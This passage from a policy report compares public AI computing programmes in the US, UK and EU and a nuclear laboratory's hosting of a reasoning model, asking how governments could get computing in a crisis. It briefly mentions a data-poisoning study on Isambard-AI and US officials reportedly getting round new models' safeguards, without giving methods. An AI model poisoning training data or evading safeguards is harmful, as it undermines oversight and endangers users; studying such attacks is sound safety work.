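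If all the companies left, researchers would still have the federal machines and open-weight models, but they would lose many of the newer chips and nearly all access to closed models. More of them would compete for federal machines that were already busy. The operations center could not buy replacements under the terms of its award, so NSF would have to find the money elsewhere or wait for the new facility in Texas. Katie Antypas, who directs NSF's cyberinfrastructure office, called the partners' contributions "critical" in an NSF statement.

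For government analysis, when computing is available matters more than how much is available on average. Free computing is most likely to disappear during a chip shortage, which is when an agency would need a reserve.

The bills would do little about this. The House version of the CREATE AI Act would fund NAIRR through donations from federal agencies and industry instead of new appropriations, according to MeriTalk. The Great American AI Act draft also authorizes private donations of cash, services and property, and does not specify an amount of public money for NAIRR.

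Gifts can also raise doubts about independence. Brandi Geurkink, who leads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew (2025) that programs like NAIRR can help researchers if they safeguard the independence of the work. A regulator would have a greater need for such safeguards, because an agency investigating a cloud company could not comfortably run its analysis on servers that company had donated.

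### The case for leaving it to researchers

NAIRR's supporters can reply that it was never supposed to do any of this. Ashley Atkins, the operations center's deputy director, describes its focus as "basic AI and AI-enabled scientific research and innovation" that leads to new companies and products, along with training people to use AI. Nagar and Eaves argue for public support on the economic grounds that universities produce knowledge everyone can use but collect little of the money it makes, and so cannot outbid companies for chips. A federal agency with an urgent question, by contrast, can at least ask Congress for a budget.

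NAIRR's pool is small, and each chip an agency took would come from a researcher, as when COVID work lengthened the queues on Frontera. That is a good reason not to turn NAIRR into an emergency reserve without adding to it. But NAIRR could still serve a separate group of government users with its own funding. The portal, trained staff and relationships with providers will exist anyway, so the government could pay for additional machines in the pool on the 2021 blueprint's terms without building a second organization.

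### California's CalCompute

California has considered its own public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would serve researchers and startups. The plan is part of SB 53, a 2025 state law better known for its safety rules for frontier AI developers. When Nagar and Eaves examined the bill in August 2025, it only set up a group to study the project and gave no specifics.

The final law kept that approach. It assigns the planning to a consortium within the state's Government Operations Agency, calls for a report by January 1, 2027, and favors the University of California as the host. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. CalCompute therefore still seems to be a plan, with no chips for a state agency to use in an emergency. The report could specify whether state analysts may use the cluster at all, and whose work would stop if they needed it within a day. These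 rules would be easier to set now than to add later.

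## The UK AI Research Resource

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) already gives researchers and small companies free time on publicly funded supercomputers. A rule lets officials pause other users' jobs to make room for urgent work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched AIRR in July 2025 and sets its policy. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, runs most of the competitions for time. By September 2026, official guidance had started naming a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade instead of DSIT.

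### The machines

Most of the capacity is in Isambard-AI, a machine that Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied and the University of Bristol runs. It has 5,448 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, which by CSET's estimate makes it about as large as the whole initial NAIRR pilot. The government put in £225 million, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used* (2025). The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* reports that the machine went from concept to operation in under two years, compared with three to five for most supercomputers of this size.

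The University of Cambridge runs the rest of AIRR. Its first AIRR machine, Dawn, had 1,024 Intel chips. The UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) announced £36 million for an upgrade with AMD chips by the spring. Cambridge launched the new machine, Zenith, in June and opened it to early users in August. The government's current *AI Research Resource* page lists Isambard-AI and Zenith but no longer Dawn. Buying from AMD as well as Nvidia makes AIRR less dependent on one supplier. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* (2026) advises that code written for Nvidia chips in PyTorch, a common AI toolkit, generally runs unchanged on Zenith.

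DSIT plans to build a much bigger machine. In July 2026, its *Expression of Interest* (2026) invited research organizations to offer a site for the £750 million system. The first phase should start in early 2028 and the full service in the 2029–30 financial year. DSIT wants to spend £400 million on chips specialized for inference, including some new designs, and the rest on established hardware and the data center. Such a machine would suit a ministry better than one built mainly for training. DSIT will keep control of who may use the system, whoever hosts it.

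The new system is part of a commitment to expand AIRR twentyfold. In DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government promised over £1 billion to raise capacity from 21 exaflops in 2025 to 420 by 2030. An exaflop is a thousand petaflops, but these figures are for the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. On the higher-precision measure used by the COVID-19 consortium, Isambard-AI reaches only about 200 petaflops. At Isambard-AI's price, £1 billion would buy about 93 exaflops, so computing would have to become roughly four times cheaper to meet the target, which is plausible over five years.

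Even if AIRR meets its target of twentyfold growth in five years, it will probably shrink relative to computing capacity elsewhere. The target requires growth of about 1.8-fold a year, and Epoch AI put the latest annual growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold. Isambard-AI's grant ends in December 2029, with an option for one more year.

### How projects get time

UKRI and DSIT have offered time in awards of very different sizes.

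| Route | Open to | Chip-hours per project | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers, businesses, charities, public research bodies | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organizations | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | As for Gateway | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months |
| AI for Science (closed December 2025) | Researchers in priority fields | 200,000–1 million | 6 months |
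| AI Open Access (closed July 2026) | Researchers and AI developers in priority fields | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

A Gateway award would keep about 60 chips busy for a week. The largest Open Access award would keep 160 busy for a year.

Gateway is the simplest route. One official checks that the project is in scope, would benefit from AIRR and raises no compliance concerns. UKRI's *AIRR Gateway route* (2025) sets a maximum of two months from application to access.

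UKRI originally planned to have two outside experts review each application to the Innovator route (UKRI, *AIRR Innovator route*, 2025). A month later, it issued rules for the same competition that made the applicants the reviewers (UKRI, 2025). UKRI calls this distributed peer review and expects it to be faster because nobody has to recruit a panel.

After the reviews, UKRI sorts the applications into three tiers. The top tier gets computing time first, and if there isn't enough for every application in it, UKRI picks some of the winners at random. Any remaining hours go to the middle tier, again with some random selection. The bottom tier gets nothing. Applications must pass a quality threshold before they can enter a draw.

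A draw seems sensible for research proposals, because reviewers can usually tell a good one from a bad one but may not reliably rank two good ones, and a draw requires no further reviewing. It would be poorly suited to deciding whether an energy ministry gets its diesel analysis. Peer review would also show the ministry's question to competing applicants, some of them from private companies.

The larger competitions use the same tiers. AI for Science offered 8 million chip-hours across the two machines, enough for between 8 and 40 projects, and used independent reviewers. The 2026 competition, described in UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), offered up to 8 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI alone, about a sixth of what the machine can deliver in a year. Its applicants each review up to five of the other proposals, and UKRI rejects anyone who misses the review deadline. Applications closed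 on July 17, and the first projects could start on August 24.

AIRR has moved faster at least once. On June 30, 2025, just before the full machine opened, the government invited university and public research groups to propose short projects on Isambard-AI. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gave applicants a week to answer 17 questions and promised that a panel of AI researchers would judge the proposals rapidly. Defense and national security was one of the four subjects. But this was a pilot, and even this process was too slow for a ministry in a crisis.

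### National priorities and the power to pause

Until recently, the main aim in allocating British public computing was to keep the machines fully used. DSIT criticized this in the Roadmap and proposed to favor national priorities and a few large projects over many small ones, though AIRR would be open to all.

It divided future capacity into three tracks. General use would cover shorter projects from the public sector, universities and industry. A second track would support scientific missions such as fusion, new materials and medical research, the fields in the two large competitions. The third would reserve capacity for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Each of these two bodies decides how to use its share. The Sovereign AI Unit has offered start-ups up to a million chip-hours each.

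The Roadmap also includes a principle that NAIRR lacks, "Acting fast in times of crisis," with public health threats and security scenarios as DSIT's examples. The principle has some practical effect because UKRI reserves the right to pause projects for "urgent national requirements" in *AIRR compute opportunity*, its guidance for AI for Science. UKRI repeated the condition in the Open Access competition. It promises to give as much notice as possible and to help with rescheduling.

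This pre-emption could free a lot of computing. If the Open Access projects spread their 8 million hours evenly over six to twelve months, pausing all of them would release 900 to 1,800 chips. Researchers accept the condition when they apply, so nobody would have to negotiate with them during an emergency.

UKRI and DSIT have published much less about what happens next. The guidance has no criteria for what counts as an urgent requirement, no procedure for a department to make a request, and no deadline for an answer. It also doesn't cover the accounts, installed model and data approvals that a ministry would need before it could use the freed chips. Britain has the machines that the 2021 American blueprint lacked, but not the office that the blueprint proposed for settling such matters, or the annual exercise.

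### Which public bodies can apply

In its July 2026 notice about the new supercomputer, DSIT described AIRR as free for researchers, small companies and "public sector organisations." Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had told Parliament the same in February (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*), but the application rules are narrower.

UKRI lists businesses, charities, nonprofit organizations and research organizations as eligible for Gateway and Innovator. Research organizations include health service bodies and public sector research establishments such as the Met Office, the national weather service, but not ministries. In the cloud pilot of July 2026, the government offered about 20 projects up to £400,000 each of commercial cloud computing, but only small and medium-sized businesses were eligible. Open Access comes closest to the promise, because UKRI explicitly invited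 applicants from the "public sector".

Even there, the work had to be research and development in one of the priority fields. This condition comes from the grant that funded Isambard-AI. The grant terms, in the University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, define research by the Frascati Manual, the international standard governments use to decide what counts as research and development. As at NAIRR, a study of AI forecasting might qualify, but urgent advice to a minister probably would not.

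A public body that qualifies may also have to pay part of a project's cost. AIRR doesn't charge for computing, but subsidy rules limit the share of a project's cost that free computing can cover for non-academic applicants. On the Innovator route, the limit for a large organization was 50 percent for a feasibility study and 25 percent for more applied development. If UKRI treated a department as a large organization, a department that received £100,000 worth of computing for a feasibility study would have to spend at least £100,000 of its own money on the project, for example on software development or staff training.

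Public laboratories and hospitals can therefore use AIRR much as universities do. A ministry's best chance is to work through one of them.

### The AI Security Institute's prior claim

One government body does not have to compete for access. When the UK government announced Isambard-AI in late 2023, it promised "priority access" for the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new team studying the risks of advanced AI, including its use in biological weapons and cyberattacks. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* repeated the promise, and Bristol's grant terms name the Taskforce among the public bodies the machine should support. The Taskforce soon became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute.

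The Roadmap turned the institute's priority access into a dedicated track. The institute allocates its own share according to its needs, without an outside panel, so it can change its plans within a day if its staff agree. DSIT justified this by the institute's need to work "independently, flexibly, and at scale," an argument that a ministry's crisis analysts could also make.

It is hard to tell how much computing the institute has used. DSIT did not specify how many chips the institute's track would get. In *UK Sovereign AI*, Andy Hazell (2026) of Bristol's supercomputing center reports that Oliver Ilott, a senior DSIT official, described one study that the institute ran on Isambard-AI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The study concerned data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text in the material that a model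 will learn from. The institute therefore uses the machine for substantial research, but it is unclear how many hours the study took or whether any other project had to wait.

The arrangement would be easy to copy for policy analysis. A copy would need a reserved share of computing, a body with the authority to use it, and staff who can run models. The existing arrangement would not help other departments, because the institute allocates its capacity according to its own mission. That mission might cover an AI-assisted cyberattack on fuel depots, but it would not cover an ordinary diesel shortage.

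### Sorting the public's answers with AI

British officials already use AI for policy analysis, but their best-documented tool, Consult, does not depend on AIRR. It sorts the public's responses to government consultations. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside DSIT, built it to replace work that civil servants do by hand or pay contractors to do. The government runs 500 to 600 consultations a year, some of which attract more than 100,000 responses. In *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, it estimates that processing the responses costs about £20 million a year.

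Consult uses a language model to read the responses to a question and propose a list of themes. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, these might include freedom of choice or making healthy food cheaper. The officials in charge edit and approve the list. The model then assigns each response to one or more of the approved themes, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

The largest published test is the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which used a consultation about reforming disability benefits. Across 17 questions, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. They saw the themes Consult had assigned and changed any they disagreed with. The team measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. For example, if Consult assigns two themes and the reviewer keeps both but adds a third, that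 response scores 0.8.

Consult's answers scored an average of 0.816 against those of a single reviewer, who left them unchanged 73 percent of the time. Two people reviewing the same response scored 0.710 against each other and gave identical answers 65 percent of the time. The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

The comparison is biased in Consult's favor for two reasons. First, every reviewer started from Consult's answers, and people tend to accept plausible suggestions, especially when they spend a median of only 19 seconds on each response. Second, the difference between two reviewers' versions reflects both reviewers' edits, while the difference between Consult's version and a reviewer's reflects only that reviewer's edits. Consult would therefore tend to agree with a reviewer more closely than the reviewers agreed with each other, even if it were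 no better than they were.

An earlier and much smaller test avoided this by having people label the responses. Two policy advisors each labeled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior colleague decided the correct answers. DSIT's *Consult* reports that the AI matched the senior colleague's themes 62 percent of the time, while the two advisors matched them 70 to 73 percent of the time. The advisors matched each other only 62 percent of the time, so the task is partly subjective. But on this evidence, Consult was somewhat worse than the people it would replace. It took three minutes instead of six hours and cost a four-hundredth as much.

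The errors may not matter much for policy, because officials mostly want to know which themes were most common. In the benefits consultation, the reviewers' changes moved a theme by half a place in the ranking on average, and only 4 of 140 themes moved more than two places. Rare points are a bigger worry, because reviewers added almost three times as many themes as they removed, and an unusual objection can be the important one. An evaluation by French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures gave a lower F1 score of 0.76 but nearly the same ranking of themes as expert reviewers.

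In the diesel crisis, a tool like this could sort thousands of messages from hauliers and farmers in an afternoon, but it could not forecast when the strait will reopen or compare ways of rationing.

### American models on American clouds

Consult depended on American companies for its model and its servers. DSIT's record from May 2025 lists the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI made and Microsoft hosted on its Azure cloud. The Incubator's own software ran on Amazon and Azure accounts that the Cabinet Office provided, with the Amazon servers in London. The record still lists external supplier involvement as "No", presumably because the team wrote the tool itself.

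Some common concerns about commercial AI are minor here. DSIT states that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI can see the consultation data or train models on it. The Incubator's staff have security clearance, and they publish the tool's code, so the government would not lose the software if it changed suppliers.

Even with the servers in London, it could still lose access to the model, as many users did in June 2026. Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on a Tuesday. By the end of the week, the US Commerce Department had ordered the company to block foreign access, after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff abroad. Hazell recounts that the company withdrew both models from every customer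 worldwide, including those who used them through Amazon's cloud, instead of trying to separate Americans from everyone else.

Hazell, whose employer runs Isambard-AI, calls this "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event." It is a good example, but it is not enough to make the case by itself. The models had been out for only a few days, so few departments could have come to rely on them, and a newer model in the same line, Fable 5.2, was publicly available by November. A consultation takes months, so its analysts could wait out an interruption or go back to doing the work by hand. The energy ministry would not have time for either if it lost its model on the second day of its week. A public supercomputer also could not have kept Fable 5 running without the weights.

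The government does not seem to want to replace American models. Ilott said in June that he wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models. The government could still keep a fallback, and much of what it would need already exists. Doubleword, a British start-up, already runs inference on Isambard-AI. Consult sends its prompts through a general interface, so its engineers could probably connect an open-weight model without rebuilding the tool.

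They would have to repeat the evaluation, because one model's scores do not apply to another. They would also need approval to process sensitive government data at Bristol and permission to use a research machine for everyday government work. But the evaluation could start under the present rules, because comparing an open-weight model with the current one on old consultations is a feasibility study, and a Gateway award would probably cover the computing. The Alan Turing Institute would be a natural applicant, since it helped the Department for Transport build a similar tool for its 55 or so consultations a year.

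## The EU's AI factories and gigafactories

Britain's power to pause research projects in an emergency appears only in the guidance for particular competitions. The European Union, by contrast, has written emergency access into law. Since 2021 it has had the right to call for direct access to the supercomputers it funds jointly with national governments.

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which the EU set up in Luxembourg in 2018, buys these machines. Its board represents the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members, according to EU Space's *High-Performance Computing* (2026). EuroHPC is now expanding into AI in two stages. The AI factories, which are opening gradually this year, are public supercomputers with support services. The AI gigafactories will be several times larger, and companies will build and run them. EuroHPC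 is still waiting for bids for the gigafactories. A ministry would have different rights in a factory than in a gigafactory.

### Shared machines, shared time

EuroHPC splits the cost of a supercomputer with the country or countries that host it, and the EU gets machine time in proportion to what it pays. The EU's 2021 regulation on EuroHPC sets out three kinds of machine.

| Kind of machine | Owner | Most the EU may pay | Most machine time the EU may get |
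|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | EuroHPC | 50 percent of buying and running costs | 50 percent |
| Mid-range | EuroHPC and the host countries | 35 percent of buying and running costs | 35 percent |
| Industrial-grade | EuroHPC, alone or with companies | 35 percent of buying costs | 35 percent |

The host countries get the rest of the computing time. A government that hosts a large machine can therefore allocate at least half of the machine's time, and its ministries may do better to apply to their own government than to the EU. A government that has not helped to pay for a machine can only apply for part of the EU's share.

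A hosting entity, usually a national computing center, runs each EuroHPC computer under an agreement with EuroHPC that covers service quality, security and how the center accounts for machine time. EuroHPC's board decides who may use the EU's share.

EuroHPC counts 12 supercomputers, including Alice Recoque in France, which will not arrive until 2027. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). By October 2025, EuroHPC had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, according to Wood's *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (2025). That is an average of about 62,000 node-hours per project, enough to run 370 nodes for a week.

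### What the factories and antennas add

An AI factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with data storage, programming facilities, training and specialists who help people build models and applications. The EU has selected 19 factories and 13 antennas. Antennas are smaller centers that offer local help to users in countries without a factory and connect them to a factory elsewhere.

The program includes 15 new supercomputers and one major upgrade. According to EU Space, it is expected to increase European AI computing capacity fivefold. The largest factories should have about 25,000 advanced chips each, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI.

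The factories' specialists could matter as much to a ministry as the chips. In 2020, the epidemiologists whose work was closest to policy also needed the most help using large computers. But EuroHPC designed the factories' support mainly for startups and small companies. Its open-ended list of sectors includes health, finance, climate and cybersecurity, but not public administration.

### Applying for the EU's share

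According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, public authorities can apply for computing time. They pay nothing for it. The 2021 regulation also lists "public sector applications" alongside research among the machines' main purposes. This entitlement is broader than what NAIRR or the British AIRR offers, where a government body has to present its work as research. An energy ministry could in principle apply to EuroHPC simply to run an analysis tool.

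A ministry would still have to apply through a call. *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, from the Czech national supercomputing center IT4Innovations, lists the deadlines. Development access, for writing and testing software, has a deadline on the first of every month, and applicants hear within three weeks. The call for AI in science has six deadlines a year, and decisions take up to a month. Regular access, for large projects, has two deadlines a year, and decisions take up to four months, or six for the very largest projects. A ministry that missed the regular deadline of March 30 would have to wait for the one on September 4 and might not get an answer until January 2027.

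The 2021 regulation also requires most users to openly share what they learn. It exempts small companies working on their own innovations, but it does not exempt governments. EuroHPC's board writes the detailed rules and could presumably make an exception for a paper on which hauliers' diesel supplies to cut first, but the ministry would need to get it before the crisis.

Companies also have complaints about this system. EuroHPC gives out fixed amounts of time for fixed periods, whereas a business can rent chips from a commercial cloud within minutes and keep them for as long as it pays. Under Article 18 of the regulation, companies using the machines commercially pay market prices and together may use no more than 20 percent of the EU's time on any machine, which is at most a tenth of the total time on a high-end machine.

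EuroHPC has responded with three access tracks for industry, called Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale. They give startups and small companies quick access "with minimal administrative overhead," according to the EU Space slides. This should help a startup that wants to train a model. It helps less if the startup then has to serve customers from the same chips for years, and a ministry that wanted to keep a model on standby would have the same difficulty. Because the tracks are for companies, a startup may also get access to a machine faster than the government that helped pay for it.

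### Emergency access under Article 17(9)

One clause of the 2021 regulation bypasses the calls. Under Article 17(9), EuroHPC's executive director "shall grant direct access" when the Union requests it for any of these purposes:

- initiatives that the Union considers essential for emergency services, such as those related to health or climate
- emergencies and crisis management
- cases that the Union considers essential for its security and defense

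The wording does not allow the executive director to refuse, and the clause is still in force. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended the law this January. It kept the clause and deleted an older rule that the machines should focus on civilian uses.

A closed shipping strait and a diesel shortage would surely count as a crisis, but the energy ministry could not invoke the clause itself. The request has to come from the Union, which in practice probably means the Commission. The ministry would first have to persuade EU officials to make it, and several other governments would probably be asking in the same week.

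It is uncertain how much computing the clause would provide. It belongs to an article about the EU's own share of machine time, so it probably does not cover the host country's share. The regulation lets EuroHPC's board set the conditions. Slides by ENCCS (2021), Sweden's supercomputing competence center, describe a rule from before the current law took effect, under which the board could grant only "a small percentage" of time without a call, for emergencies or strategic European initiatives. The 2021 law moved the decision on emergencies from the board to the executive director, which should be faster. If the board has kept the small percentage, though, the reserve is also small. At 5 percent, for example, the EU's half of a machine with 25,000 chips would provide about 600 chips.

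The regulation does not mention stopping other users' running jobs. This may matter less than it seems, because most supercomputer jobs finish within a day or so and a center can free many nodes by holding back new jobs.

The EU has used a related clause. Article 17(8) lets the board set special rules for projects that are strategic for the Union, and the main beneficiary has been Destination Earth, a Commission program that builds detailed computer models of the planet to simulate climate and extreme weather. A board decision published by EuroHPC JU shows the procedure:

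1. The Commission gives an opinion on whether the project is strategic.
2. The executive director assesses the technical side of the request.
3. The board discusses the assessment and decides whether to endorse it.

The board repeated this process in October 2026 for Destination Earth's computing time in 2027 and 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*. Destination Earth is the best precedent for a permanent policy-analysis service, because this public program holds computing time for years without competing in the calls. Wood also lists training European language models as a strategic use.

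The emergency clause may never have been tested in practice. None of the board decisions that EuroHPC published between late July and late November 2026 concerns an emergency, but this is weak evidence because the executive director can act without one.

EU law therefore provides a reserve, at least on paper. As in Britain, it covers the chips but not the setup work. A ministry could do much of that work beforehand through development access, which gives successful applicants a modest amount of computing time for up to 12 months. In a crisis, the Commission would then only need to request more time on a system that already worked.

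### The gigafactories

The January 2026 regulation set up gigafactories as a different kind of partnership, in which a consortium led by industry builds and operates the site. The EU pays up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and one or more participating states must at least match that contribution. The consortium pays for everything else, including running costs. A gigafactory has to handle very large AI models "from development to large-scale inference," so nobody needs special permission to run a finished model there.

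The Council of the European Union let EuroHPC choose between owning part of the equipment and committing in advance to buy computing time of the same value. EuroHPC chose to buy time, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an analysis by the European think tank Open Future. The companies have to raise the money to build the gigafactories, and the public commitment assures them of some income once the facilities open.

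Each public contributor gets computing time in proportion to its contribution, for at least five years. If the EU pays the full 17 percent and the states only match it, the public share is 34 percent, and the consortium can sell the other 66 percent.

EuroHPC opened the call on July 30, 2026. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, describes two lots:

| | Smaller sites | Larger sites |
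|---|---|---|
| Maximum number | 4 | 3 |
| EU money per site, first phase | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Advanced chips at first, compared with Europe's most powerful AI factory | at least as many | up to twice as many |
| Advanced chips after expansion | at least 3 times as many | at least 4 times as many |

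If all seven sites received the maximum, the EU would pay €5 billion, and matching national money would bring the total to the €10 billion that the Commission advertises. But only the €1 billion in EU funding for the first phase is firm. Open Future points out that the other €4 billion depends on a post-2027 EU budget that has not yet been adopted. Stan (2026) made the same point in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* on the day the call opened.

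The early public share may also be well below 34 percent. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per chip. At that price, a first-phase site with 25,000 chips would cost about £1 billion, and the EU's €100 million would buy roughly 2,000 chips, less than a tenth of the site. Several European governments would then share less computing than Britain has in Isambard-AI alone. After expansion to 100,000 chips, a full 17 percent share would be 17,000 chips, a substantial resource.

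Public control is limited as well. The Commission and the states that pay for a site will sit on a governance body that must approve certain decisions in advance, such as changing the owner, moving critical assets out of the EU, or taking on a foreign customer whose use of the site raises security concerns. But the consortium will run the site day to day, so the public members could not order it to clear other work off the machine in a crisis.

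### Waiting for bids

The call was due to close on November 12. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids and had moved the deadline to December 3. On November 30, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), a Europa Press story, reported a second extension, to December 30, to give bidders for the larger sites more time. The Commission still plans to make its awards in early 2027.

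Consortia usually submit large bids at the last moment, so the absence of bids three weeks before the deadline does not prove a lack of interest. At least one consortium, in Spain, is preparing a bid. It includes the national and Catalan governments, Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. But two postponements do suggest that the terms are hard to meet. Brussels made them harder in mid-November by raising the chip requirements, which pushes bidders toward Nvidia's most expensive products, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).

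EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gives the winners 18 months to begin operations, so they would start in the second half of 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that this usually takes more than twice as long in Germany. Bristol built its machine quickly, but it was less than a quarter of the size of even a first-phase gigafactory. A bidder with a finished building and a power connection might meet the deadline, but a ministry shouldn't plan on having the capacity before 2029.

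### Who will use them, and whose chips

The companies that build gigafactories need customers for at least two-thirds of the capacity, and Europe may not have enough of them. The tender asks bidders for evidence of demand, such as letters of intent and signed contracts. Bidders can count demand from international companies, including hyperscalers (giant cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google). The think tank Open Future found that these customers could keep operational control of the services they run on their part of the site, and that those services might not have to meet the site's sovereignty conditions. It sees a contradiction, since sites meant to reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies may need revenue from those companies.

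Under the tender, dependence on a few large customers should be temporary. Bidders that start out this way must present "clear, proportionate, and time-bound" plans to bring in more European customers. Their success depends on how quickly European demand grows. Open Future argues that the EU is also betting on the kind of demand, because European AI might develop in ways that do not need such large sites.

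Underused sites would have one advantage for a government that wants a reserve, because idle chips are the easiest to call on. But an operator with empty racks and loans to repay will look for long contracts, most likely with hyperscalers, and those contracts will take up the spare capacity.

In a June report to the European Parliament, the Commission warned that public authorities would keep relying on American AI providers, putting continuity of service and the confidentiality of data at risk. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) quotes the report and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technological sovereignty, who called computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe."

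The gigafactories will mostly run on American chips. Following up on the EU's trade deal with the United States, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. It says consortia may still buy from any supplier in Europe or a like-minded country, and may set aside part of their purchases for European startups.

In a crisis, depending on foreign chips is less dangerous than depending on a foreign service, which can end abruptly, as access to Anthropic's new models did in June. An American export ban would stop a gigafactory's next delivery and eventually its spare parts and software updates, but the chips already installed would keep working through the ministry's week and probably for a good while longer. This protection covers the public share of a site. A ministry that instead bought a hyperscaler's service there would be about as exposed as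 it is now.

### What public authorities are promised

Public authorities should find a gigafactory easier to use than a supercomputer. EuroHPC plans a commercial style of service with secure cloud access, specialist support and inference as a standard product, so a ministry might be able to send questions to a running model without installing one. Public-law bodies, which should include ministries, can use the EU's share for free. Eighteen member states have joined the purchase and will have their own computing time. The others, including the Netherlands, Belgium and Austria, would depend on the EU's share or buy time like any other customer.

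Public authorities would also have some say over which models are available. The Council of the European Union allows EuroHPC to give free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models, provided public authorities across Europe can use the results. These models would add to the open-weight models that European and Swiss groups have already released. For a closed model, the ministry would still need the developer's consent, and it would have to provide its own diesel experts.

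The emergency clause, Article 17(9), probably does not apply to gigafactories. It covers "EuroHPC supercomputers," which EuroHPC owns or co-owns, and under the tender EuroHPC will own no part of a gigafactory. The new article on gigafactories contains no emergency provision. Gigafactories, though larger and more suitable, would therefore come with weaker emergency rights than the older supercomputers.

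EuroHPC's board could still correct this. It has to write special rules for using the EU's share on strategic and security-related projects, and it has to agree on service terms with each winner before a site opens. The law already guarantees EU-funded research projects reserved capacity and priority in scheduling. The board could extend both to crisis analysis, name an official who can request them, and set a deadline in hours for the operator to respond. Operators would accept these terms more readily now, while they are competing for public money, than after they have sold the rest of the capacity.

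## Which models a government machine can run

A government with its own chips still needs a model to run on them. It can persuade a developer to install a closed model on its machine, or it can download an open-weight model or use one that public institutions have trained. The clearest example of the first approach is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, where OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on a government supercomputer called Venado in 2025.

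### How the weights got to Los Alamos

In its agreement of January 30, 2025, OpenAI committed to work with Microsoft to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado (OpenAI, *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). The o-series were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that it would move Venado to a classified network.

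A computer on such a network can't send questions to OpenAI's servers or download anything from them, so the weights had to come to the machine:

1. In May 2025, OpenAI staff arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.
2. The laboratory ran o3 on Venado for several months while the machine was still doing a wide range of scientific research.
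3. In August, it moved Venado to the classified network, where the model could work with nuclear weapons data.

The process took about four months from agreement to delivery and seven months to classified use. The energy ministry with a week to decide on diesel rationing would need to have finished this beforehand.

A developer might agree to install a model's weights at Los Alamos and refuse elsewhere. Anyone who stole a copy of the weights could run the model, so the developer has to trust the building and everyone with access to the machine. A weapons laboratory has vetted staff and a network with no outside connection. A research machine such as Britain's Isambard-AI has outside users from universities and companies, so a developer would probably want at least a separate, closed section of it. Isambard-AI's chips would be no obstacle, because they are the same type as those in Los Alamos's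 Venado. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) lists 2,560 of these Grace Hopper chips in Venado, and Isambard-AI has more than twice as many.

### Who uses the model, and for what

Researchers at Los Alamos and the other two American nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, use Venado by typing questions at their desks, much as people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

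The laboratory planned to use Venado to study how plutonium ages and to guard against biological threats, among other national security work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, also mentioned analyzing diagnostic data, designing better experiments and running its facilities more efficiently.

It is much less clear what o3 has achieved. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits Venado with advances in materials, disease treatment and the resilience of the power grid during its first year, but o3 was probably on the machine for little of that time. Grider's most vivid example, in which researchers give a simulated weapon a defect and "blow it up 1000 different ways," describes physics simulation, which the laboratory was doing long before it had a language model. The heavy demand shows that scientists find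 o3 convenient, and perhaps useful, but is weak evidence of how often its answers are right.

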